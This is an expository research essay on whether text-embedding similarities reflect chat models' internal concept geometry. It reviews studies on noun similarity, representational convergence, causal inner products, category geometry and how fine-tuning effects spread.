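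$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{ratings, triplets}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{ratings}}\times r_{\text{triplets}}}}$$

If the two tasks correlate at .50, and their reliabilities are .40 and .90, the corrected correlation is .50/.60, or .83. Most of the apparent incoherence would then be due to unreliable ratings. If both reliabilities were .90, the corrected correlation would be only .56, and the tasks would be measuring different things. Estimating reliability requires varying the wording and order of the questions, because a model at temperature zero can repeat the same mistake every time and appear perfectly reliable. A bias present in every version of the question would still look like a real difference between the tasks.

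By the same calculation, if a chat model's ratings have a reliability of .40, even a perfect measure of the similarities behind them would correlate with the ratings at only √.40, or about .63. A weak correlation between embedding cosines and the ratings might therefore result from unreliable ratings rather than poor embeddings. This could partly explain why Bai and colleagues' embedding scores correlated with GPT-4's word pairings at .36 for individual prompts but at .72 after averaging the prompts in each category.

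## Five thousand nouns in eight models

Schiekiera and colleagues came closest to fully testing whether measurements from outside a model recover its internal similarity. They used 5,000 common English nouns and eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used each model's hidden states to compute a table of similarities between the nouns, then checked how well five other tables matched it: two from the model's own answers, two from older word vectors, and one from the hidden states of the other seven models.

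### From answers to a similarity table

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue such as "dog" with 16 other nouns and had to pick the two most similar or closely related to it. The instructions gave "cat" and "leash" as a good answer for "dog", so the task covers related things as well as similar ones. For each cue, a program shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so each appeared as an option exactly once. This took about 1.6 million questions per model. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and had to write five associated words, 126 times per cue. Across all eight models, the two tasks produced more than 17.5 million responses.

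Each cue then gets a row of counts. In the forced-choice table, the row for "dog" has a 1 for each of the roughly 626 nouns the model picked and a 0 for the others. Two cues are similar if the model picked many of the same nouns for both. Picking "cat" for "dog" does not itself make the two rows more similar, because "cat" is never an option when "cat" is the cue.

Some nouns are popular answers for almost any cue, so Schiekiera and colleagues reweighted the counts by positive pointwise mutual information before taking cosines:

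$$\mathrm{PPMI}(i,j)=\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right)$$

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all choices in which the model picked word *j* for cue *i*, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the shares that involve cue *i* and word *j*, respectively. In the forced-choice task, every cue has nearly the same number of choices, so a noun that the model picked for *c* of the 5,000 cues gets a weight of about log(5,000/*c*). A noun picked for 2,500 cues has a weight of 0.7, and one picked for 50 has a weight of 4.6.

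The free-association rows contain much less information. The models gave over 600 usable answers per cue, but these included only about 22 different words on average. Many pairs of cues probably share no answers, which gives them a similarity of zero however related they are.

### Four contexts for a hidden state

A noun's hidden state depends on the text before it, so Schiekiera and colleagues extracted it in four ways. They averaged it over 50 web sentences containing the noun, and they took it from three fixed prompts: the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", the forced-choice instructions without the options, and the free-association instructions. In each fixed prompt, the same text precedes every noun, so any difference between two hidden states comes from the nouns themselves. With the web sentences, differences in topic and word sense also contribute.

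They did this at every layer, mean-centred the vectors to remove what they all share, and computed their cosine similarities. The table gives averages over all models, layers and contexts. The last two columns give the fraction of a noun's nearest neighbours in the hidden states that are also its nearest neighbours by the other measure.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Correlation | Of 5 neighbours | Of 200 neighbours |
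|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | .74 | .51 | .56 |
| The model's own forced choices | .43 | .20 | .29 |
| FastText | .20 | .15 | .21 |
| The model's own free associations | .18 | .18 | below .18 |
| BERT | .11 | .16 | .19 |

The other models' hidden states were a much better guide than the model's own answers. Schiekiera and colleagues say the forced choices recover about 58% of the alignment that the other models achieve (.43/.74). But the forced choices account for 18% of the variance and the other models for 55%, so by that measure the ratio is only about a third. The comparison favours the other models, because their table averages about 250 layers, which removes a lot of noise, and uses the same contexts and formula as the target table.

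Forced choice has a smaller advantage in identifying nearest neighbours. On average, one in five of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states is also among its five nearest by forced choice, compared with one in a thousand by chance. But free association, BERT and FastText do almost as well. Forced choice is therefore better mainly at capturing the broad arrangement of the nouns rather than each noun's nearest neighbours.

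Schiekiera and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers help predict its hidden-state similarities beyond what the other sources provide. They fitted a regression on pairs from 4,000 nouns, then predicted the similarities of all 499,500 pairs among the other 1,000. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding both kinds of answer raised this to 58.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the forced choices. The gain reached 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with web sentences. Without mean-centring, the average gain from forced choices fell from 2.2 points to 0.4.

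A classifier identified with 99.96% accuracy which of the eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities. But if some models' choices overlap more than others', the classifier could have relied on how high the similarities were overall, so the result is weak evidence that the models disagree about which concepts are close.

How well forced choices match hidden states also depends on the model, context, layer and nouns. The average correlation was .35 with web sentences and .46 with either set of task instructions. Individual models ranged from .08 (Qwen2.5 7B with web sentences) to .55 (Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions). The match was best about 72% of the way through the network with web sentences, and about 30% of the way through with the other three contexts. It was also better for the most common third of the nouns (.47) than for the least common third (.37).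 The correlation was higher for forced choices than for free associations by .32 for nouns about thinking, but by only .10 for foods. Comparing an embedding model with one layer in one context could therefore give an encouraging or a discouraging result for the same two models, depending on the layer and context chosen.

### What the weak results for FastText and BERT leave open

FastText and BERT were poor proxies for the hidden states, but neither is a modern text-embedding model. FastText has one fixed vector per word. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and the study used its final layer, apparently without the mean-centring it applied to the chat models. Neither had contrastive training, and both are far smaller than the generative models that many current embedding models are built from.

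The results give a modern embedding model a target. If its table captures only what generative models have in common, its correlation with the model under study would be about .74 times its correlation with the other models' shared table. To match the .43 correlation of the model's own forced choices, it would need to correlate at about .58 with the shared table. That seems achievable if embedding models and generative models arrange concepts similarly.

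### The argument from convergence

The best reason to expect this is that neural networks in general may be converging on similar arrangements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

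Huh and colleagues measure how similar two models are by comparing each item's nearest neighbours. If the three nearest neighbours of "robin" are "sparrow", "finch" and "wren" in one model and "sparrow", "wren" and "worm" in another, the score for "robin" is 2/3, and the models' score is the average over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar neighbours. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer arrangements will work for a model that has to do many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

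If the hypothesis is right, text-embedding-3-small and a chat model would have learned roughly the same similarities from the same world, so it would matter much less that they share no weights.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, give evidence that embedding models share structure. They built a system called vec2vec that learns to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's, using a million passages embedded by each model, with no passages in common. A second network is trained to detect translated vectors, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that this network can't distinguish from real vectors. Training also requires that a vector translated there and back ends up where it started, and that translation preserves the similarities between vectors.

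Granite and GTR have different architectures, and their untranslated vectors for the same passage had an average cosine of about zero. After translation from Granite to GTR, the average was 0.80, and the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right passage 99% of the time. The matches are better evidence than the cosines. When Jha and colleagues translated from GTR to E5, the average cosine was 0.83 and 84% of the matches were right, but a simpler baseline also averaged 0.83 with almost no right matches. Hospital records were harder for translators trained on general text, with between 1% and 100% of matches right, depending on the pair of models.

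However, the main tests involved only embedding models. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective, whereas the proxy requires agreement between models trained with different objectives. And vec2vec is a neural network that can change the angles between vectors as it translates them, so it can succeed even if the two models' cosines differ.

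### Which kind of agreement survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' width and depth, even without real similarity. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores from randomly shuffled items, and most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

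*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. Earlier comparisons measured *which* items are close at the local scale but *how* close they are at the global scale, so they changed two things at once. When the paper separated the two, convergence weakened at both scales as the test required closer agreement on distances. If this is right, "birds are closer to reptiles than to tools" may carry over from one model to another but the size of the gap may not, which is another reason to prefer rankings to raw cosines.

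*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) finds that relations between concepts match across language models, and match much better when the words appear in real contexts than in scrambled ones. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) finds strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes but only weak agreement between families. The weak agreement seems to conflict with the correlation of .74 in the noun study, where only one of the eight models was a Qwen, but *Beyond Linear Concepts* compares curved structures that a separate method finds in the hidden states, which is probably a stricter test than correlating tables of cosines.

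*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares embedding models with one another and chat models with one another, using linear CKA. This measure compares two tables of dot products after centring and gives 1 if they match except for scale. Pairs of commercial embedding models scored between 0.595 and 0.881, and many pairs of chat models scored above 0.5. The paper doesn't report a score between an embedding model and a chat model, which would have been more useful here.

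Gorbett and Jana also found that a linear map could convert Qwen2.5 7B's final hidden states into a form that Llama 3 8B's unembeddings could decode. The combination answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, the same as Qwen on its own. Maps between the models' middle layers scored zero, which they take as evidence that the models are compatible only near their outputs. But the test seems to have sent the converted middle-layer states straight to Llama's unembeddings, which normally receive only final-layer states, so Llama's own middle-layer states might have failed in the same way. A linear map can also change cosines, so the success at the final layer does not establish that the two models rank pairs of concepts alike.

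Some philosophical objections matter less for the proxy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching patterns of similarity cannot determine what a representation is about. A state that responds to horses, and sometimes to cows in the dark, might represent horses or "horse or dark cow", and comparing similarity scores can't show which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that there is no reason to think they converge on reality. The proxy requires only that two models agree with each other, which they could do even if both were wrong about the world.

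### Embedding models and their own bases

No published study seems to have correlated the similarities from a current embedding model with those from the hidden states of the generative model it came from, though a few come close.

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) compared eight embedding models with the generative models they were built from, including LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. Six of the eight had gone through contrastive training, and two used only a prompt. The researchers scored each text's embedding against the base model's unembeddings, the same way the base model scores possible next tokens. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease" and "birds". The original models' vectors mostly gave words like "and" and "the". The base model's output layer can therefore still partly decode the embeddings, which suggests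 that contrastive training does not build an entirely new space.

They then measured how far the embeddings had moved, on average, along each of the main directions in the base model's space. In most of the models, nearly all of the average movement was along one direction, which mainly favoured uninformative tokens. Opposite movements cancel in an average, however, so training may also have changed the similarities between words. If "birds" moves five units one way and "reptiles" five units the other way, the average movement is zero, although the two are now ten units further apart. The result therefore doesn't show that training only removes a shared component, or that mean-centring the base model's vectors would have much the same effect. Nie and colleagues also expect that adjusting this one direction would not make the base model's vectors as good as those from contrastive training.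 If so, training must have changed something else too.

In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) take the less favourable view that contrastive training discards the meaning of the model's outputs. The parrot example is compatible with this, since "disease" and "birds" describe the question, not the answer the model would give. They instead leave the generative model unchanged and train a few added tokens to compress the model's own response into a vector. This vector might be a better proxy for behaviour, although an ordinary embedding model also guides the training.

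*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compares how 25 embedding models and six generative models process the same texts. In embedding models built on generative ones, a text's nearest neighbours become more stable in later layers, much as they do in generative models. BERT-style embedding models hardly show this pattern. Converting a generative model into an embedding model therefore seems to preserve something about how the network works, but the two models' stable neighbours may still differ.

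In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of related generative models the same contrastive training on 1.6 million examples. One pair was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and a version of it with further reinforcement learning. The resulting embedding models had nearly identical scores on a large multilingual benchmark (46.19 and 46.25), but only about 60% of the five nearest neighbours were the same in both.

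Another pair of models, whose training had differed more, shared about 10% of their neighbours before contrastive training and 13% after it. This is evidence against the idea that contrastive training imposes the same arrangement on every base model, at least for close neighbours. The overall arrangements, however, became more alike as measured by CKA. But the items were individual tokens in solutions to maths problems, and the figures average over all layers, so concepts compared at the final layer might behave differently. Chan and colleagues did not compare a generative model with the embedding model made from it, although they had trained everything needed to do so.

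### Specifying the missing experiment

The 5,000 nouns would suit a comparison of Qwen and Llama chat models with embedding models built from the same bases, because Schiekiera and colleagues have released their code and the models' answers. Chan and colleagues' recipe would provide the same contrastive training for both bases. The result would be a small table of correlations, shown here with invented numbers:

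| | Qwen chat model's hidden states | Llama chat model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen embedding model | .60 | .54 |
| Llama embedding model | .53 | .58 |

In this example, the average correlation is .59 for models with the same base and .535 for models with different bases. The embedding models would be fairly good proxies, clearly better than FastText was in the noun study, but a shared base would add only .055. Almost any good embedding model would then do about as well, which would help people who study closed models. If the correlations were instead .60 and .25, an embedding from a different family would be a poor substitute.

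The researcher would have to choose the layer and context using one half of the nouns and report correlations from the other half. They would also have to fix the embedding model's instruction in advance, because it can change which sentences are closest. In an example from Nie and colleagues, an embedding model put a sentence about enjoying a movie closer to one about *not* enjoying it (0.82) than to another about enjoying a film (0.72). With an instruction to classify emotions, the order reversed, with similarities of 0.81 to the sentence about not enjoying it and 0.83 to the other. The researcher should also compute the correlations separately within categories such as animals and foods.

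In a simpler version that needs no hidden states, anyone could embed the 5,000 nouns with text-embedding-3-small and correlate the resulting table of cosine similarities with the released forced choices of all eight models. For a closed chat model, the researcher would have to collect the choices, and the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of nouns. Using 500 nouns instead of 5,000 would reduce the number of questions from 1.6 million to 16,000, but the table built from the answers would be noisier.

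## Whether a model uses the similarity its vectors show

Suppose this experiment found that an embedding model's cosines matched those of a chat model's hidden states for all 5,000 nouns. The embedding model's cosines would then show how the chat model arranges birds, reptiles and tools internally. But the chat model's answers also depend on the layers after the hidden state, which may respond strongly to some numbers in that state and ignore others. Cosine counts every number equally, so two concepts can have a high cosine because of numbers that barely affect what the model writes.

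### The same outputs from different similarities

The simplest network in which this can happen is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights, *W*₁, to get a hidden state, then multiplies that by a second table, *W*₂, to get the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which hidden states are compatible with a given set of outputs. The outputs depend only on the product of the two tables, so the first table can change in any way that the second undoes. As with the recommender system's users and films, this gives different hidden states but the same outputs.

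As an invented example, consider a network that takes one of three words and gives two scores, one for being alive and one for flying. A robin should get (1, 1), a lizard (1, 0) and a kite (0, 1). All five networks below give exactly these scores:

| Network | Hidden states for robin, lizard, kite | Robin–lizard cosine | Robin–kite cosine | Lizard–kite cosine | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
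| Plain | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 6 |
| "Alive" tripled | (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 | 21.1 |
| "Flies" tripled | (1, 3), (1, 0), (0, 3) | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0 | 21.1 |
| Unread number added | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 56 |
| Smallest weights | (1.07, 0), (0.54, 0.71), (0.54, −0.71) | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.27 | 5.5 |

The robin is closer to the lizard in one network and closer to the kite in another, so the outputs don't determine even the ranking of the pairs. In the network with an added number, the lizard and the kite look almost identical only because of that number, which the second layer multiplies by zero. Networks with the same cosines can also compute different things, for example if one outputs only the first number of the plain hidden states and another outputs only the second.

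Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden states can change without affecting its outputs by arranging them into the shape of an elephant. They also changed the hidden states of a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits, so that its states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit as before for every training image.

The similarities are fixed again if the network's sum of squared weights must also be as small as possible. Braun and colleagues prove that all linear networks meeting this condition have the same dot products between hidden states, and therefore the same cosines. In the example, the smallest sum is about 5.5, and the robin is then equally close to the lizard and the kite. Minimizing the size of the hidden states together with the second layer's weights also fixes the dot products, though not always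 at the same values.

A network might end up with small weights because they make it robust to random errors in the weights. The hidden state multiplies any error in a second-layer weight, and the second layer multiplies any error in a first-layer weight, so large numbers in either place increase the resulting error in the output. Even the unread number can cause errors, because a small error in its zero weight would let a 5 affect the output. All five networks give the same output for every input, noisy or not, so neither input noise nor accuracy on new data favours one of them. In the digit network, most of the transformations that enlarged the hidden layer or rescaled its weights also made it more sensitive to errors in the weights.

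When Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift without changing the networks' outputs, the RSA correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, even if both computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant only when both networks had to minimize their weights or hidden states. A high RSA score between two chat models is therefore better evidence that they behave similarly if training has pushed both towards small weights or hidden states.

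There is some reason to think that a model uses the similarity its vectors show. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour arrangements in which the vectors for independent concepts are almost perpendicular, although the next-token loss doesn't require this. Such a tendency could help explain why the hidden states of eight separately trained chat models agreed so well in the noun study. But Braun and colleagues' proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and nobody trains a language model to the smallest possible weights.

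### A cosine derived from the unembeddings

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose replacing ordinary cosine with a measure that takes a model's vocabulary into account. Adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the model's probabilities. Neither does multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix, provided that the final hidden states change to compensate. Both operations can change the cosines, so deciding which cosines are right requires some principle beyond training.

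Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. A word's language and its gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive the causal inner product:

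$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\,b$$

Here *a* and *b* are differences between unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king", and Cov(*u*) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot. Suppose the unembeddings have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no covariance. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, so they are perpendicular by this measure.

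The measure has a real advantage over cosine. Multiplying every unembedding by *A* changes the covariance to *A*Cov(*u*)*A*ᵀ, and *A* then cancels:

$$(Aa)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)\,A^\top\big)^{-1}(Ab)=a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\,b$$

All the equivalent versions of a model therefore give the same result. But the principle allows a family of inner products, and Park and colleagues say they have no principled reason for choosing this one over the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the broader idea that models represent concepts as directions, describing it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

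Park, Choe and Veitch tested the measure on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction much more than the differences between random words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of related concepts, such as two that concern verbs.

They also used the measure to change the model's output. After the text "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state made it "queen", and adding more pushed "king" out of the top five. The shift toward "queen" is close to guaranteed, because adding any vector with a positive dot product with "queen" minus "king" makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". A similar test was more informative. The vector left the model's preference between "king" and "King" about the same,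 so it changed gender without also changing capitalization.

### Categories at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend this approach to categories like "animal" and "bird". If a vector represents "animal", adding it to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. They prove that the "animal" vector must then be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors, and to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors.

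The vectors (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird" meet both conditions. "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5, which comes entirely from the "animal" part they share. The theory also implies that every animal word has the same dot product with the "animal" vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". A perfect representation of this kind could not represent some animals as more typical than others, although Park and colleagues expect the dot products to vary somewhat in real models.

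They tested the theory on Gemma 2B using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of concepts. For each of 593 noun categories, they estimated a vector from some of the category's words, then used it to score the remaining members and random words. Under the theory, members should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words.

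*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for right angles between categories. It repeats the original analysis with invented categories of random words, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and gets much the same plots. An untrained model with random unembeddings also produces such plots, as does a set of emotions. Words for joy are spread around zero on the "sadness" axis, although one might expect them to have negative values because joy is the opposite of sadness.

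According to the critique, the measure itself creates the right angles. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings, which gives them equal variance in every direction. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, this could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Suppose the vectors for "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the vector for an invented category containing them is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from "toaster" leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), whose dot product with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The category vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between itself and the vector of its member, as the theory requires, even though the category is meaningless.

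Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors with 2,048 entries usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero anyway. A near-zero cosine between two concepts is expected if the concepts are unrelated, but also if their vectors are meaningless.

In a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked good baselines. Park calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for "sadness" and "joy", so they are not quite perpendicular and far from opposite. A positive value makes some sense if both vectors share an "emotion" part, as "mammal" and "bird" share an "animal" part.

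Park and colleagues responded mainly with a better control, which estimated the two vectors from separate words. Shuffled words had given right angles when the larger category included all the words of the smaller one, as in the toaster example. In that example, using separate words would mean averaging only "penguin" and "jelly", which gives (0, 1/2, 1/2). Subtracting this average from "toaster" gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), whose dot product with the average is −1/2, so the two vectors are no longer at right angles. In the real model, the right angles also disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real categories. This is good evidence that the unembeddings contain information about categories, which the original plots alone could not show.

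Right angles between a model's concept vectors are not evidence that the model uses them for anything. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives a simpler account of where this geometry comes from. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and the association falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each extra step between them. Nava and Wyart prove that, under an idealized version of this pattern, the main directions of variation among word2vec vectors first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this geometry in real word2vec vectors and a close match in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Word2vec has no later layers that could reason about a hierarchy, so finding the same geometry in Gemma doesn't establish that Gemma has a mechanism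 for reasoning about one.

### Opposites that do not point in opposite directions

Some researchers compare the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in hidden states instead of whole words. Each feature has a vector and a label for the kind of text that activates it. If the model had one scale running from sad to happy, one might expect the cosine between a "happy" feature and a "sad" feature to be near −1.

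In Gemma 2 2B, features with opposite labels don't tend to point in opposite directions. Across 20 such pairs in each of two layers, the average cosine was about the same as for random pairs. The features that did point in opposite directions were mostly unrelated. For example, one pair with a cosine of −0.99 combined a feature for "Great" in names and titles with one for questions about measurements.

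These cosines show that opposite labels are a poor guide to the direction of a feature's vector, but the model may still treat happiness and sadness as opposites. Suppose the "happy" vector is (1, 0), the "sad" vector is (0, 1), and a later layer takes the dot product of each with (1, −1). The results are 1 and −1, so the two features have exactly opposite effects although their cosine is 0. The labels are also only summaries, and an inaccurate one could make two features seem like opposites when they aren't.

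Adding the vectors to the model's hidden states tests how they affect its answers, which their cosine similarity can't show. This gave weak evidence of such opposite effects. When the model was asked "How are you?", adding the "sad" vector alone led to sadder answers in 8 of 20 attempts, and adding it while subtracting the "happy" vector did so in 12 of 20. Adding the "happy" vector alone led to happier answers in 7 of 20 attempts, and adding it while subtracting the "sad" vector did so in 11 of 20. With only 20 attempts each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

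### Training a model on geometry alone

When a model's geometry and behaviour are correlated, something else may cause both. Larger models, for example, might have tidier hidden states and also give better answers, without the tidiness contributing to the answers. Researchers can test for this with an intervention, in which they change the geometry and check whether the behaviour changes too.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a learning game. On each turn, the model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", chooses left or right, and then gets feedback. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who understands the game can realize this after one mistake and answer correctly for the other words before getting feedback on them, while a player who has only memorized each word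 has to relearn them one by one. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the next new word after the first mistake.

The study covered 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The geometry tended to be more regular in sessions where the model showed inference, meaning that changing the rule moved the hidden states for different words in more similar directions. But larger models also showed inference more often (a correlation of .83 with the logarithm of model size), so this comparison alone could not establish that the geometry helped.

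For the intervention, Zeng and Wang trained the models further with a loss that rewarded only regular geometry, without the usual training to predict the next token. They sorted the hidden states into eight groups by which rule applied, which answer was correct and what the payoff was. The loss made the differences between groups parallel. For instance, if a change of rule moves one group from (1, 0) to (1, 2), it should move another from (4, 0) to (4, 2), not to (6, 0).

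The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first new word after a mistake rose from 45%, slightly worse than guessing, to 63%. The effect depended on which layers the loss applied to:

| Layers trained | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 4.8 points (not significant) |
| Middle third | 16.6 points |
| Upper third | 20.6 points |
| All | 17.8 points |

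The weak result for the lower layers suggests that not just any further training on these texts would have helped. Training on the middle or upper layers also made the geometry there more regular, while training on the lower layers didn't. Ordinary training on the game worked much better, raising the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. It also made the geometry more regular, even though its loss had no term for geometry.

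However, two features of the training weaken this evidence. The training grouped hidden states by the true rule, the correct answer and the payoff, so the models may have learned something about the game from the grouping itself. Zeng and Wang don't describe a control that uses the same loss with those labels shuffled. If shuffled groups helped nearly as much, the regular geometry of the real groups could not explain the improvement. The training also changed the models' weights, which could affect behaviour in ways that the geometry measures don't capture. Adding a vector to a hidden state, as Park, Choe and Veitch did, is a cleaner test in that respect because it leaves the weights unchanged.

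Even if the regular geometry did cause the improvement, this wouldn't support using ordinary cosines between concepts, because the loss compared differences between hidden states, not the states themselves. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state would bring all their cosines close to 1 without changing any of the differences.

A similar intervention could test whether a chat model uses the similarity between its hidden states for "birds" and "reptiles". One could move the hidden state for "reptiles" part of the way towards the one for "birds" and see whether the model becomes more likely to apply to reptiles what it has just read about birds. Moving it the same distance towards "tools" and in random directions would show whether the effect depends on the direction or whether any disturbance of that size produces it.

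### Predicting where fine-tuning spreads

Researchers might also use embedding similarity to predict the effects of training. If someone fine-tunes a chat model to behave differently when the topic is birds, a high cosine between "birds" and "reptiles" might suggest that the new behaviour will spread to reptiles before it spreads to tools.

What matters for such spread, at least for small updates, is whether two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Suppose that a model gives the number *f*(*x*) for an input *x*, that this number is too low by *e*, and that one step of training with a squared-error loss corrects part of the error. For a small step size *η*, the answer for another input *x*′ changes by approximately

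$$\Delta f(x')\approx\eta\,e\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the answer for *x* would change with a small increase in each weight. If the gradients for *x* and *x*′ are perpendicular, training on *x* barely changes the answer for *x*′, however similar the inputs look.

The distance between two inputs can be misleading about how much training on one changes the answer for the other, even in a linear model, where the gradient is just the input. Training on (1, 0) until its answer rises by 1 raises the answer for (10, 0) by 10 but doesn't change the answer for (0, 1), although (0, 1) is much closer to (1, 0). In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues derive a general lower limit on how much the answers to other inputs must change when a model learns a few new examples. The limit depends on how much the gradients for the new examples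 overlap with those for the other inputs. In their experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, this overlap tracked the changes well, but the distance between inputs did not predict them. Keeping the weights close to their original values didn't prevent the changes.

These experiments did not use text embeddings or category names, and cosine differs from distance. In the linear model, the cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, which correctly predicts no spread between them. A text embedding's cosine could predict spread in a chat model if it happened to correlate with the overlap of the chat model's gradients, but there is no particular reason to expect contrastive training to produce this correlation.

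Awasthi and colleagues mention an example that suggests how the prediction could go wrong. Fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds can make it answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The cosine between "birds" and "reptiles" would not predict this, because the age of the language spread, not the topic. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune one chat model on modern bird names and another on archaic ones, measure how much each model's answers about a few dozen other topics change, and correlate the changes with the topics' embedding similarity to "birds". The embedding similarities would be the same for both models, so the cosines could not predict any difference between the models in where the behaviour spread.
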